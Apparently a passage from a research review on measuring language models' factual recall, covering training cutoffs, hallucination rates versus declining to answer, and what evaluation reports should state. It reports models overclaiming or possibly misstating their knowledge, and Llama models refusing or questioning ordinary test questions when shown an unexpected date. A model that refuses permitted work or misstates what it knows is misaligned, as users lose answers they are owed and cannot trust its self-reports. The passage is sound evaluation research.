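GPT-5 may still have been honest when it denied knowing the values. The options for each number are about one typical month's change apart, so a model that remembers only that Intel traded in the mid-fifties could pick $55.51 and truthfully deny knowing the exact price. The results for share prices fit this explanation, since GPT-5 chose the correct price 59 per cent of the time but claimed to know only 5 per cent of the prices. Even a rough memory is enough to spoil a forecasting test. The results show that GPT-5 can recognise many of these values, but not that it can state them unprompted.

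Qian and colleagues also told the model to answer as if it were the last day of the month before the event. The instruction reduced GPT-5's claims of prior knowledge from 39 to 1 per cent but left its accuracy almost unchanged, at 75 per cent.

Other models claimed more knowledge than they had. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell to chance for the period after mid-2021, but it still claimed knowledge of the period up to early 2023. Meta gives its training cutoff as December 2023. The measured end dates depend on the thresholds used to define them. For GPT-4o, a different threshold widened the gap between the end of its knowledge and the end of its claims from one quarter to six quarters.

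Two other new tests measure what models can answer instead of relying on a cutoff date. *FinCutBench* (2026) reports closed-book accuracy for each month, and *FutureBench* (2026) first checks which questions a model can answer without supporting text. Both methods are safer than assuming a model can recall everything from before its cutoff and nothing from after it.

### Guessing and declining

Accuracy rewards guessing. A model that answers every question will get some right by luck, while one that declines when unsure gets nothing for those questions. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test that measures the two tendencies separately. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the current version has 3,000 private questions, which models answer once in their own words and without tools. The testing firm reports two figures besides accuracy:

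hallucination rate = wrong answers / questions not answered correctly

score = percentage correct − percentage wrong

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), published on 30 September, compares two models that behave very differently. The rows for wrong and declined answers below are calculated from the published figures:

| | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, % | 50 | 63 |
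| Hallucination rate, % | 15 | 51 |
| Wrong, % of all questions | 8 | 19 |
| Declined, % of all questions | 42 | 18 |
| Score | 42 | 43 |

GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate of 51 per cent is easy to misread because it is a percentage of only the questions the model didn't get right. The model gave a wrong answer to about 19 per cent of all the questions.

The 13-point difference in accuracy doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra can recall more facts, because the two models would have had the same accuracy if Gemini 4 Argon had answered the questions it declined and got 30 per cent of them right. The score doesn't show which model can recall more either, because it also depends on how well each model selects which questions to answer. A guess raises the score on average only if it has more than a 50 per cent chance of being right, whereas a guess with any chance of being right raises accuracy on average.

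These figures also change with the questions. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that were public or had become too easy, revised faulty ones and added new ones. Gemini 4 Argon's hallucination rate then fell from 15 to 4 per cent, though Google had not announced a new version, so September's figures can't be compared with later ones. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that, on the revised test, Gemini 4 Carbon had an accuracy of 58 per cent, a hallucination rate of 11 per cent and a score of 54. Claude Opus 5.5 had a hallucination rate of 50 per cent and a score of 48, which implies an accuracy of about 65 per cent. It gave more correct answers than Gemini 4 Carbon but lost more points for wrong ones.

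A high hallucination rate can therefore go with extensive knowledge. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59 per cent, but only Claude Fable 5.2 was more accurate, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). A low rate does not show that a model knows much either, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. An earlier ranking in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* put MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, in first place with 1 per cent.

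A low accuracy score can reflect refusals rather than a lack of knowledge or skill, even when the refusals have nothing to do with the question. The chat template for some Llama models states a knowledge cutoff of December 2023 directly above the current date. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) found that changing only the current date could lower these models' scores on standard tests by 10 points or more. In those cases, the models refused or questioned the date in 11 to 52 per cent of their outputs.

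### What to report

A recall result is hard to interpret without the full prompt, including the chat template, any system prompt and any date. In the Vietnamese tests, adding a sentence telling the model it was a helpful assistant changed some individual results by up to 45 points. A provider can also add text that researchers never see. One reseller's version of GPT-5.5 could state the current date although the researchers had not supplied it.

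Researchers should also give the model's exact version and provider, not only its name, and say whether thinking was on. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) compared 103 hosted versions of open models with copies that the firm ran itself, and 24 were significantly less accurate. Its tests cover reasoning, tool use and long documents, but compressed parameters or a cap on answer length could affect recall too. Turning thinking off in a request may not work, so it helps to check how many tokens the model used. When Phan and Nguyen disabled thinking, several models still reasoned on at least 79 per cent of questions.

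A report should include the sampling temperature, top-p and number of samples, and preferably results from more than one run. Phan and Nguyen ran one test of Claude Sonnet 5.5 three times, and only 56 per cent of the questions got the same grade every time. Overall rates in their repeated tests varied by up to 10 points.

The scoring rule can matter more than any of these settings. When asked plainly about the old Vietnamese addresses, Claude Fable 5.1 gave the new province alone in 2 per cent of cases but mentioned it in 86 per cent, usually after naming the old one. Both figures are correct, so a reader needs to know whether the score includes answers that also name the old province.

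Abstentions need to be counted separately from correct, partly correct and wrong answers. The grade that Calderon and colleagues use leaves them out. If the five incorrect answers about fact C had been refusals, its grade would be 3/3 and the fact would pass, even though a user would get the correct answer less than half the time. Leaving out abstentions makes little difference in WikiProfile, where fewer than 5 per cent of answers are classed as neither right nor wrong, but it could matter a lot for a model as cautious as Gemini 4 Argon.

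Finally, a report should explain how the researchers chose their settings. Choosing the best wording on the same questions used for the score makes the result a little too high, as Khalil and Mourad acknowledge about their area test. Phan and Nguyen wrote down their main criteria before scoring the final test and marked which analyses came later, so readers can tell which results might be partly due to a search for interesting ones.

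For the invented model and its four facts, all this fits into a few lines:

> We ran Model M (version of 1 October 2026) locally with thinking off. We asked bare questions in the standard chat template, with no system prompt or date, and took eight samples per question at temperature 1 and top-p 1 in a single run. We fixed the wording and settings before testing, and counted exact matches and listed aliases as correct. There were no refusals or partial answers. Mean accuracy on direct questions was 59 per cent. A majority of samples were correct for 50 per cent of these questions, and at least one was correct for 75 per cent. For 25 per cent of facts, a majority were correct in both directions. The score for source-text completion was 75 per cent.
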